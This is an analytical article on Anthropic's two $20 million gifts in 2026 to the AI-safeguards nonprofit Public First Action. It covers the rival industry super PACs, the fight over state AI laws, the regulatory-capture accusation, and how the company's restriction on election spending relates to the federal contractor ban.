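# Anthropic's $20 million donation to Public First Action in 2026

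## The donation and the groups around it

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns in the United States for safeguards on artificial intelligence. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead the group, which has three sister committees that spend money on elections. The announcement came less than nine months before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, which would decide control of Congress. In July Anthropic gave another $20 million.

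In its post, Anthropic (2026) called the recipient "a new bipartisan 501(c)(4)" and listed the policies the group would work for: openness from leading AI developers about how they manage risk, a federal framework that would leave state laws standing unless Congress passed stronger safeguards, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic disclosed the gift voluntarily. Federal election law does not require Public First Action to report its donors. Two months later, Anthropic was still the only publicly named donor, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

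Much of the press treated the donation as election funding. Rozen wrote in Reuters's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* that the company would "spend $20 million to back U.S. political candidates", and Semafor's headline, *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026), wrongly called the recipient a super PAC. In its post, Anthropic had named no candidate and mentioned no limit on how the group could use the money. It said only later that it had ruled out election spending.

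### Nonprofits, super PACs and employee-funded PACs

In the United States, a political group's legal form determines what it may do and whether it must name its donors. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a social-welfare nonprofit. It may do some election work, as long as this is not its primary activity, and it does not have to name its donors publicly. It may also run issue advertisements, which can praise or criticise a politician by name but do not tell viewers how to vote. According to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, these advertisements must avoid words such as "vote for", "elect" and "defeat", and a group that avoids them has to give the government only a yearly tax filing with the total it raised.

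A super PAC is a political committee that may raise unlimited sums from individuals, unions and companies, and spend them on urging people to vote for or against a candidate. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), and it may not give money to a candidate's campaign. Companies can also have an employee-funded PAC, an older kind of committee that collects voluntary contributions from staff, up to a legal cap, and gives directly to candidates. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, recalled in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that in earlier elections Silicon Valley's money came mainly through such PACs and executives' own donations.

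When a nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing names the nonprofit as the donor but not the people or companies that fund the nonprofit. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million in this way to Jobs and Democracy PAC, its Democratic sister committee, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Smaller transfers began in the network's first weeks. Citation Needed's *Public First*, an entry in an online tracker of corporate political spending, lists $50,000 from the nonprofit on 24 December 2025 and $1 million on 24 February 2026, twelve days after Anthropic's announcement. The dates do not show whose money was transferred, since the group had other donors.

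### The dispute over state AI laws

The dispute behind the donation is over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. Congress has been slow to write rules for AI, and several states have written their own. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires the largest AI companies to publish safety protocols and report safety incidents. Much of the industry would prefer a single national standard and warns of a "patchwork" of state rules. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax and spending package. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, attributes that margin to public outcry. By 20 November The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, was warning of a second attempt, which also failed.

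In December 2025 Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order against state AI rules. Briefly's *Anthropic to donate $20m to US political group backing AI regulation* cites the order as an example of the federal efforts that Public First Action opposes. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself repeal a state law, so a lasting override still needed Congress. Both sides therefore had a reason to care who held seats in Congress after the midterms.

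Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC network, and Public First Action both support a federal framework for AI, but they disagree about what states should get in return for giving up their own laws. Leading the Future calls for a "national regulatory framework", a phrase that NOTUS describes as an industry euphemism for blocking states from enforcing AI laws. Public First Action would let federal law displace state laws if Congress replaced them with stronger safeguards.

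### Leading the Future

The industry organised first, in August 2025, when a group of technology executives and investors launched Leading the Future with a plan to spend $100 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*). The group said it aimed to fight policies that would "stifle innovation", give China the lead in AI or hold back the technology's benefits, and to fight politicians who support such policies. One of its two leaders, Zac Moffatt, was digital director of Mitt Romney's campaign. The other, Josh Vlasto, worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and is also a strategist for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC.

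Leading the Future was modelled on Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. According to the blogger danieleth's *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, the advertisements leave out the industry's own cause and talk about whatever voters care about most, such as health care or inflation. Their purpose is to show other politicians that opposing the industry will hurt them politically, whatever voters think of crypto or AI. According to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025), Leading the Future named Alex Bores as its first target on 17 November 2025. Bores, a New York state legislator, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan.

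The network also includes both super PACs and a nonprofit. Think Big and American Mission are super PACs that work in Democratic and Republican primaries, respectively, while Build American AI is a nonprofit advocacy arm that does not have to name its donors. This difference matters for the figure most often compared with Anthropic's $20 million, the $125 million that Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised in the second half of 2025. Leading the Future's own FEC filing for the period showed $50.3 million, NOTUS reported. Nearly all of it came from four people who gave $12.5 million each: OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Outside donors gave another $500,000 to Think Big and $250,000 to American Mission. Public filings therefore accounted for about $51 million, roughly $74 million less than the announced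 total.

Part of the difference between the announced and disclosed money may have been held by the nonprofit, and part was probably pledges. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* in Bloomberg reported that Leading the Future claimed $70 million on hand and tens of millions more "committed". The next quarter's figures are consistent with this. Between January and the end of March, the super PAC took in another $25 million, which brought its disclosed total to $75.54 million in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, while the total the network claimed rose only from $125 million to a little over $140 million. The gap narrowed but was still more than $60 million.

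The large OpenAI-linked gifts to Leading the Future in the same tracker's list of top donors are from Brockman and his wife as individuals, though people often say as shorthand that OpenAI funds the group. Anthropic gave to Public First Action as a company.

### The Public First network

Carson and Stewart set up their network in direct response. Carson, a former House member from Oklahoma, and Stewart, a former House member from Utah, were already working on AI policy. Carson was president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Stewart chaired a new AI team at the America First Policy Institute, introduced that October in *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025). The network's launch can be dated to 25 November 2025. The two men announced it on a Tuesday, according to a news summary on the Institute for Family Studies site, and their Republican super PAC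 registered on 25 November, which was a Tuesday, according to Citation Needed.

Public First Action, the nonprofit that received Anthropic's money, is the parent organisation. Defending Our Values is the Republican super PAC, led by Stewart, and Jobs and Democracy PAC is the Democratic one, led by Carson. A third super PAC, which is bipartisan and called Public First, registered on 12 December, according to Citation Needed. It raises money and passes much of it on to the other two. Press accounts were slow to include it. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* still counted two super PACs on the day of the gift.

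The founders set a goal of $50 million at the launch, according to a press release quoted in Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*. That was half of what Leading the Future had promised to spend. Carson professed not to mind the gap, telling NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* that his side had $50 million and 85% of public sentiment, against $100 million and 15% for the other side. Those percentages are a campaigner's claim, but a Gallup poll cited by NOTUS found that 80% of Americans supported AI safety even if it slowed development. Carson said the money was meant to reassure candidates that they could take up AI policy without a better-funded opponent destroying them for it.

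Carson raised the fundraising target from $50 million to $75 million with Anthropic's gift, CIO Insider reported. By 30 June the group said it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). These are the group's own figures, and no public list of donors supports them. They cast doubt on the common description of the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic, as Citation Needed puts it, because the February gift was less than a quarter of what the group said it had raised by June. The description may still be fair if only the donors whose names are known are counted.

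In February, Public First Action planned to support 30 to 50 candidates from both parties in state and federal races. To choose them, it prepared a questionnaire for people running for the House, the Senate, governor and state attorney general. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), the questionnaire covered transparency, child protection, effects on jobs, national security, whistleblower protections, and the division of responsibilities between the federal government and the states. By early July, the network had supported candidates in only 11 races, according to CNBC.

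### The first advertisements

Public First Action had advertisements supporting two Republican senators ready for the day of Anthropic's announcement. The nonprofit itself paid for the campaign about Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who was running for governor. Defending Our Values, the network's Republican super PAC, ran the one supporting Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who was seeking re-election.

Blackburn had opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, but the advertisements focused mainly on children and, according to Birnbaum, featured her work on online safety legislation. Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* describes the campaign as "thanking" her, as issue advertisements usually do with sitting politicians. Axios names two bills that the first advertisement supported, the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act. The group defends state laws,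 and the second bill would write into statute the national framework that Trump had called for in his order against them. But Carson praised the bill as "a rulebook that puts people first" in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, a statement from the senator's office.

The Nebraska advertisements focused on China, promoting Ricketts's support for export controls that keep advanced AI chips from foreign adversaries. Two of his own bills, the SAFE Chips Act and the MATCH Act, would limit sales to China of such chips and the equipment for making them, according to his office's *Ricketts Highlights Efforts to Pass Year-round E15, Combat Communist China* (2026). Public First Action did not say at the time what either campaign would cost. Because a super PAC ran the Nebraska campaign, its spending later became public. Transformer counted $262,625, all of it in the primary.

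### Timeline, November 2025 to November 2026

- 17 November 2025: Leading the Future names Alex Bores as its first target.
- 25 November 2025: Carson and Stewart announce Public First and its two party super PACs.
- 12 December 2025: The network's third, bipartisan super PAC registers.
- December 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- 12 February 2026: Anthropic announces its $20 million gift, and the Blackburn and Ricketts campaigns begin.
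- 19 February 2026: The network's Democratic arm is spending $450,000 to support Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).
- April 2026: Anthropic says that it had barred the use of its money to influence federal elections.
- 23 June 2026: Bores loses the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who takes 39% of the vote, as Fortune (2026) reports.
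- 30 June 2026: Public First Action says that it has raised more than $80 million.
- 21 July 2026: Anthropic (2026) announces a second $20 million and says that neither gift may be used to influence any candidate's election.
- 3 November 2026: Midterm elections take place, and Ricketts keeps his Senate seat.

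## Anthropic's reasons and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's first reason for the donation was the speed of AI progress. AI went from simple chatbots in 2023 to agents that could complete complex tasks by early 2026. As an example, the company said it had to redesign a difficult hiring test for software engineers several times because successive models beat each version. Anthropic wrote that people already misuse such models to automate cyberattacks and may later use them to help produce weapons. Models can also take harmful actions that their users did not intend and do not control.

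Policy decisions over the next few years would therefore affect nearly every part of public life, yet the United States had no federal framework for AI, and Anthropic saw none coming. Anthropic cited a poll in which 69% of Americans said the government was "not doing enough to regulate the use of AI". It also said that "vast resources" had gone to political groups that opposed safeguards, while few organised efforts supported them. This was a fair description, given what Leading the Future had raised by then. The poll is weaker support, because a majority can want more regulation without a majority favouring any particular rule. Most people who answer such a question are not thinking of export controls on chips, for example.

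Anthropic anticipated the suspicion that its four policy priorities (transparency, state laws, chip exports, and biological and cyber risks) would serve its own business. It wrote that effective governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less" and that transparency rules should apply only to companies developing the most powerful models.

### The July donation

On 21 July 2026 Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million, bringing the total to $40 million. Its main new evidence was one of its own models, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company released the model only to a limited group of cyber defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers exploited them.

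Anthropic was also demanding more than before, and now called transparency alone "insufficient". It wanted developers to be required to test models that pose catastrophic risks, publish the findings, submit them to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. It also wanted governments to be able to verify safety claims, impose civil penalties and, ultimately, slow or block the deployment of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic's earlier transparency proposal was more limited. According to PPC Land, it would have required developers to publish a safety framework and a "system card" summarising each model's tests and safeguards, and allowed attorneys general to seek penalties for false statements.

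The stronger demands came in June, when Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the same theme. Amodei compared frontier models with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and wrote that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. Axios wrote in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that the company's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. It also expected new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. The Mythos example does promote the product as well as illustrate the danger, but the vulnerabilities are still real.

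### Sacks's charge

Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve the firms it regulates, for example by imposing costs that only large firms can bear. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto "czar", accused Anthropic of it on 14 October 2025, four months before the first gift. He wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

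Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Clark had shared an essay in which he described himself as "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory. The background to the exchange was SB 53, a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two weeks earlier. It requires transparency from AI developers and protects whistleblowers. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, while OpenAI said after its passage that it could "live with it".

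Sacks was still AI czar when Anthropic announced the donation in February 2026, and press coverage of the donation mentioned the accusation he had made four months earlier. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the donation itself.

He returned to the subject on 27 March 2026 on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts. By then he had left the czar's post and become co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. "They do want a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models," he said, as quoted by MRC Free Speech America, a conservative advocacy site. Companies would have to get Washington's permission to release a new model or to sell AI chips anywhere in the world, which he said would create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome". Shortform's *Anthropic's Generational Run, OpenAI Panics, AI Moats, Meta Loses Lawsuits* (2026), a summary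 of the episode, also records the permissioning remark.

Sacks may have conceded in the same conversation that Anthropic might have acted from ideology rather than a desire to freeze out competitors. MRC Free Speech America only paraphrases this remark, and Shortform's summary does not mention it. But in the next sentence the site quotes, which begins with "Regardless", Sacks calls the policy a form of capture because it "plays into the hands of the big companies". His claim would then be about the policy's effects, and it could be true even if Anthropic's fears were sincere.

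By August, Sacks was calling the regulator he feared "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. He wrote that models would wait in long queues for testing and approval, and that China would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, disagreed in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, pointing out that China's rules on data labelling and AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones. Sacks also objected to the concentration of power, writing that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks's own side thinks it is too powerful to centralise.

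### The replies

Clark called the October attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. According to The Decoder, he said the company would have preferred a federal standard and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had made no progress. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem". In a reply to Sacks that Gizmodo quotes, he said that working with startups had led Anthropic to update its views on regulation.

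Amodei followed on 21 October 2025 with a statement against "inaccurate claims" about the company. He said he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance that policy should maximise the helpful uses of AI and minimise the harmful ones (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said his firm, Greylock, had invested in it.

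Amodei gave a more specific answer in August 2026, writing on X that whether regulation protects the public or the incumbents "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tried "very hard" to make proposals that slowed down frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. He added that many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or training cost, or applied only to the most advanced models.

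Carson countered that Leading the Future's billionaire donors are the ones trying to buy favourable policy. Even if he is right, that doesn't clear Anthropic, because a regulated company can gain from strict rules as well as from weak ones.

### Who would bear the cost

One way to check Amodei's answer is to look at the policies, starting with transparency. The duties in the June framework apply only to a developer whose models take more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a measure of total computation) to train, and which either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, about 130 times the revenue threshold, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites. A startup that builds its product on another company's model would have no duties under the framework.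 The duties would fall directly on Anthropic and a small number of very large rivals, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim of damage to startups.

Anthropic could still gain an advantage over those large rivals, though probably a small one. It already publishes safety frameworks and system cards, so a law that required them would require fewer changes from it than from a competitor that publishes little. But such reports cost little compared with a research budget of a billion dollars, and any large developer could start writing them.

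Export controls are different because nearly all the burden would fall on others. American chipmakers such as Nvidia would lose sales, and Chinese developers would lose access to the best hardware. Anthropic sells no chips, and it competes with the Chinese developers. In July it also asked for action against "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. Such action would protect Anthropic's product. The company's stated reason is national security, and many people with no stake in an AI company share that concern. Still, of the four priorities, export controls most clearly serve Anthropic's commercial interest.

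Sacks has a better case on state laws, because a large company can more easily afford lawyers to follow many sets of state rules than a small one can. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are aimed at the leading developers, but a state can also regulate AI in hiring or in products for children, with no exemption for small companies. Public First Action's position would leave such laws in force until Congress enacted stronger safeguards. Anthropic's framework would preserve them even after that, because federal law would displace state law only on specific matters such as catastrophic-risk testing. Kahn, who defends regulation, accepts that compliance has economies of scale and that restaurant chains probably find it easier than small restaurants do. He adds that San Francisco, despite all its rules, still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

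The claim that Anthropic is "principally responsible" for the state laws is harder to support. The company backed SB 53 and repeatedly opposed the moratorium on state regulation, but one AI company's lobbying is unlikely to explain the Senate's near-unanimous vote to remove that moratorium.

Targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks would apply to developers whose models have dangerous abilities in those fields. They would probably burden companies that release open-weight models most, because anyone can download and run those models. In extreme cases, the framework would let an agency require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use. Anthropic can do that because customers reach its models through its own service, but a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Amodei has said he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models",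 though this requirement would be difficult to apply to them.

The June framework, which Anthropic endorsed in its July announcement, contains the heaviest duties. It would require a risk report every six months, an outside evaluator with access to the developer's most capable models, and security against spies and insiders. Penalties would rise with a company's global revenue, so the largest firms would pay the most for the same offence.

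The proposed blocking power resembles Sacks's "permissioning regime" only in part. As Anthropic drafted it, a developer would not need a licence for each new model. An agency could act if the developer had skipped a required evaluation, used an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, or given the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm. It could seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further covered models until the developer fixed the problem. Under one option, the agency would have to go to court first. The draft is closer to inspection than to licensing, although Amodei's comparison with drugs, which need approval before sale, suggests something stricter.

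Sacks's worry about new entrants applies best to well-funded ones. A company that spent $1 billion a year on research could fall under all these duties before it had any revenue, while it was still far smaller than Anthropic. Anthropic also suggests that a threshold based on what models can do may eventually make sense, because the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall. If lawmakers adopted such a threshold and also dropped the revenue and spending test, the duties could reach small companies.

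### Motive and effect

A company can believe its own warnings and still profit from the policies it recommends, so none of this settles why Anthropic wants these rules. The most direct claim about motive came from the investor Gavin Baker, who said on *All-In* in August that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker's account is second-hand, and Anthropic's communications chief called it "complete and utter nonsense".

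Anthropic's conduct is better evidence on the charge of regulatory capture, which would be stronger if the company lobbied to extend the rules to smaller companies, sought exemptions for itself, or dropped its support once a rule began to cost it money. A fall in the number of new frontier developers after such laws took effect would also support the charge, as evidence of the laws' effect.

So far, more of the evidence counts against the charge of regulatory capture. Under Anthropic's framework, complying with federal rules would not give a developer immunity from lawsuits, which is one of the most valuable things a regulated company can ask for. If the rules protected large developers in general, other large developers should have welcomed them. OpenAI accepted SB 53 only after it had passed, and its president is one of the main donors to Leading the Future. OpenAI's response is weaker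 evidence than it looks, however, because rules can favour one large company over another.

In June, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, as Kahn notes. A few weeks later, Anthropic repeated its call for a government power to block dangerous models. The government might well use that power against Anthropic, although the proposal includes limits that would help a company out of favour with the White House. The agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its decisions quickly in court.

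### Other objections

Baker also blamed Amodei for the public's negative view of AI, which he said was adding to opposition to data centres and endangering American leadership. Amodei replied that the cause was "a crisis of trust" and that marketing would not fix it. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world.

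Nolan reports that in October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". His complaint about democratic process has some merit, since the leading developers are unlikely to run one safety programme for California and another for everywhere else. But Congress could replace the California law whenever it agreed on a national one.

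Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) objects to the money itself, whatever policies it supports. The centre, which campaigns for limits on money in politics, places Anthropic in a small group of donors, including OpenAI, Andreessen and Horowitz, that gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and "dark money" groups before the midterms. Almost no other Americans can spend on that scale. Exemptions for startups do not answer this objection, because even well-designed rules would result from a debate that a few rich companies and investors had paid to shape. The centre also describes the spending as an open effort to elect candidates who will advance the donors' policies. Anthropic denies that either of its gifts had this purpose.

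## What the money was allowed to pay for

Anthropic first said in April 2026, two months after the gift, that its money could not pay for federal election work. By then, much of the press had reported that it could.

Anthropic wrote that Public First Action would "support public education about AI", promote safeguards and work with politicians of any party who shared its policy priorities. It did not write that it would spend $20 million on candidates, although Rozen reported this on 12 February and cited "a company statement". In Bloomberg, Birnbaum correctly described the recipient as an advocacy group that was backing congressional candidates, but the headline presented the candidates themselves as the recipients of the $20 million. A week later Bloomberg Government described the super PAC supporting Alex Bores as "backed by Anthropic PBC".

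The reporters' reading was natural because Anthropic had written about the need to "mobilize people and politicians", its main opponent was a super PAC network, and Public First Action had super PACs of its own.

### How the restriction came to light

Anthropic "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections", a spokesperson told Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI. The money was exclusively for the group's mission of educating the public on AI policy and promoting safe and responsible AI. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* first reported the restriction, after the publication asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had mentioned the restriction before, and Bloomberg, the Washington Post and Transformer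 itself had all assumed that the money would reach the super PACs. In July a spokesman for the network confirmed the restriction, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). The public knows the terms only from short statements like these, not from a published grant agreement.

When Anthropic announced its second $20 million in July, it ruled out using either gift for election work at any level of government, "federal, state, or local". In April the spokesperson had mentioned only federal elections. The April wording would have allowed the money to be spent on state races, and Public First Action was active in some of those, such as Marsha Blackburn's for governor of Tennessee.

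Perhaps the February terms already covered state and local races, and the spokesperson was only answering a question about federal law. Alternatively, Anthropic and the group may have widened the terms later. The first explanation is simpler, but Anthropic's statements fit either.

Some later coverage was more careful. In July, Reuters described the recipient as "a lobbying organization" in *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Sledge noted in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Anthropic had ruled out spending on elections.

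### The federal contractor ban

Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, American companies have been allowed to spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of the candidates. Federal contractors are an exception. According to Campaign Legal Center's *Contractor Violated Federal Law With Pro-DeSantis Super PAC Contribution*, Congress banned their contributions more than eighty years ago to prevent companies from buying government contracts with political money, or appearing to. The statute, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year* (2025), bars contractors from contributing "directly or indirectly" to a party, political committee or candidate for federal office, or to anyone else "for any political purpose or use". The ban does not cover state and local elections, and contractors'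 employees may still give their own money. In 2015, a court upheld the ban, rejecting the argument that it violates companies' freedom of speech.

Anthropic became subject to the ban through its Defense Department contract, which was awarded in July 2025 and worth up to $200 million. Before the gift, the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* warned that Anthropic could get around the ban by giving to the network's nonprofit, which could pass the money to a super PAC without revealing its source. Brad Carson, who was then setting up the network, would not commit to refusing Anthropic's money, and Anthropic did not respond when asked whether it would give.

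Craig Holman, a lobbyist for the watchdog group Public Citizen, told the newspaper that the arrangement would still violate the ban if the contractor's money were earmarked for the super PAC. Anthropic did the opposite by requiring the nonprofit to keep the gift out of elections. By Holman's reasoning, the gift looks lawful as long as Public First Action honours the terms. A gift with no instructions would have been harder to judge.

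The April wording covers the same elections as the ban, and the July wording goes further than the ban requires. Anthropic did not say in either statement that it restricted the gift because of its government work. The restriction became public when it did because Transformer asked about the ban, but that does not show why Anthropic imposed it.

A company that broke the ban would have faced little risk of a serious penalty. The FEC fined the Hamilton Company $56,000 over a $300,000 contribution to a super PAC in the 2020 election cycle, less than a fifth of the sum it gave. In 2017, Suffolk Construction paid $34,000 over a $200,000 contribution, in what press reports describe as the first case where the FEC enforced the ban against a gift to a super PAC. In 2014, the commission accepted Chevron's defence that one part of the company held the contracts and another made the contributions. Perplexity,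 an AI search company with government contracts, appears to have a similar arrangement. It gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Late in 2025, the FEC lacked a quorum, which stalled enforcement altogether. Holman said that none of his many complaints about indirect contributions by contractors had led to action.

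No complaint over Anthropic's gift appears to have been reported. Campaign Legal Center, which regularly files complaints against contractors, did complain to the FEC about AI money in May 2026, but about the opposing group, Leading the Future. *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) accuses that group's two party-aligned super PACs of using shell companies to hide what they were buying.

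### What Anthropic's money could still buy

The restriction still allowed Public First Action to spend the money on polling, events, policy work and issue advertising. In July, four days before the second gift, the group announced a $15 million project to persuade Republicans and conservatives to support AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Persuading voters about a policy would fit Anthropic's terms, but no public information shows whose money is paying for the project.

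An advertisement about Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, is harder to classify. Public First Action ran it in the spring, telling viewers that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking them to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Transformer pointed out that the tax authorities might not treat this as political activity, because the advertisement does not tell anyone how to vote. Transformer's tracker of election filings shows no spending on Gottheimer by the network's Democratic super PAC, which is consistent with Public First Action having run the campaign as issue advertising. It is not known whether any of Anthropic's money paid for it.

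Every House seat was up for election in November, so praising a sitting member with the words "needs leaders like" came close to asking voters to re-elect them. Election law has a category between issue advertising and open campaigning, called the "electioneering communication". It covers broadcast, cable and satellite advertisements that name a federal candidate and reach the relevant voters within a set period before an election. The sponsor must report the spending even if the advertisement never mentions voting. An advertisement that needed no report to the FEC in April could therefore need one in October. The FEC's *PUBLIC FIRST ACTION INC* page lists the group as a filer of electioneering communications.

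The scope of the restriction depends on what Anthropic means by "influence", which neither of its statements defines. An advertisement that praises a congressman to his constituents in an election year probably helps him, so a strict reading would exclude the Gottheimer campaign. If the restriction covers only advertisements that tell people how to vote, the group could spend Anthropic's money on almost any message about a politician by choosing its words carefully.

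### Whether a restricted gift frees other money

Even if Public First Action spent the whole gift on education, the gift could still increase the amount it was allowed to spend on elections. Under tax rules, election work may not be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity. Lawyers and nonprofits have typically taken this to mean that election work must make up less than half of the group's total spending.

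The following figures are illustrative, not estimates of the group's accounts. Suppose a nonprofit has $30 million that it can use for anything, and must keep election work under half of its spending. If it spends all the money, it can put just under $15 million into elections. Now a donor adds $20 million that can be used only for education. If the nonprofit spends that too, its total spending rises to $50 million and its limit on election work rises to just under $25 million. The restricted money covers most of the required non-election spending, so the nonprofit can move about $10 million of its unrestricted money to campaigns without spending any of the donor's money on elections.

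If U is the unrestricted money and R the restricted money, the most the nonprofit can spend on elections is the smaller of U and just under (U + R)/2. Restricted gifts therefore raise the limit only until it reaches U. With a second restricted gift of $20 million, half of total spending would be $35 million, but the nonprofit would still have only $30 million in unrestricted money, so the gift would raise the limit by about $5 million.

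The example assumes that the nonprofit spends all its money in the same tax year, that transfers to super PACs count in full as election work, and that issue advertisements do not count at all. It also assumes that the nonprofit wants to spend as much on elections as it can. A higher ceiling would make no difference to a group that planned to spend only $5 million on campaigns. The 50% ceiling is the assumption most open to dispute, since the rule refers to a "primary" activity and Transformer wrote that Public First Action might have to spend much less than half its money on elections. With a 20% ceiling, the same $20 million gift would raise permitted election spending from $6 million to $10 million.

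### What reached the super PACs

When Transformer reported the restriction in April, FEC filings showed a single transfer from Public First Action to its super PACs, of $50,000. Quarterly filings published within days raised the total to at least $5.5 million. Judging by the dated contributions in Citation Needed's tracker, nearly all of it moved between 17 and 24 February, within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement. That timing is consistent with the gift having freed other money, but the super PACs were also starting to spend on primaries that week, which explains it at least as well.

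By 30 September the total had reached about $24.3 million. The figures below come from Transformer's tracker pages on the network, including *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) found the same amounts in the FEC filings.

| Super PAC | Received from Public First Action | Total raised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy (Democratic) | $15.40 million | $20.74 million | 74% |
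| Defending Our Values (Republican) | $7.94 million | $8.41 million | 94% |
| Public First (bipartisan) | $1.00 million | $4.91 million | 20% |

The bipartisan super PAC passed about $4.35 million to the other two. If that money is counted only once, the nonprofit supplied roughly four-fifths of the network's super PAC money. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Public First gave another $3 million in October to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a California Democrat who has long worked on AI safety. This probably also came from the nonprofit, since Transformer's tracker shows that the Public First super PAC had less than $500,000 at the end of September.

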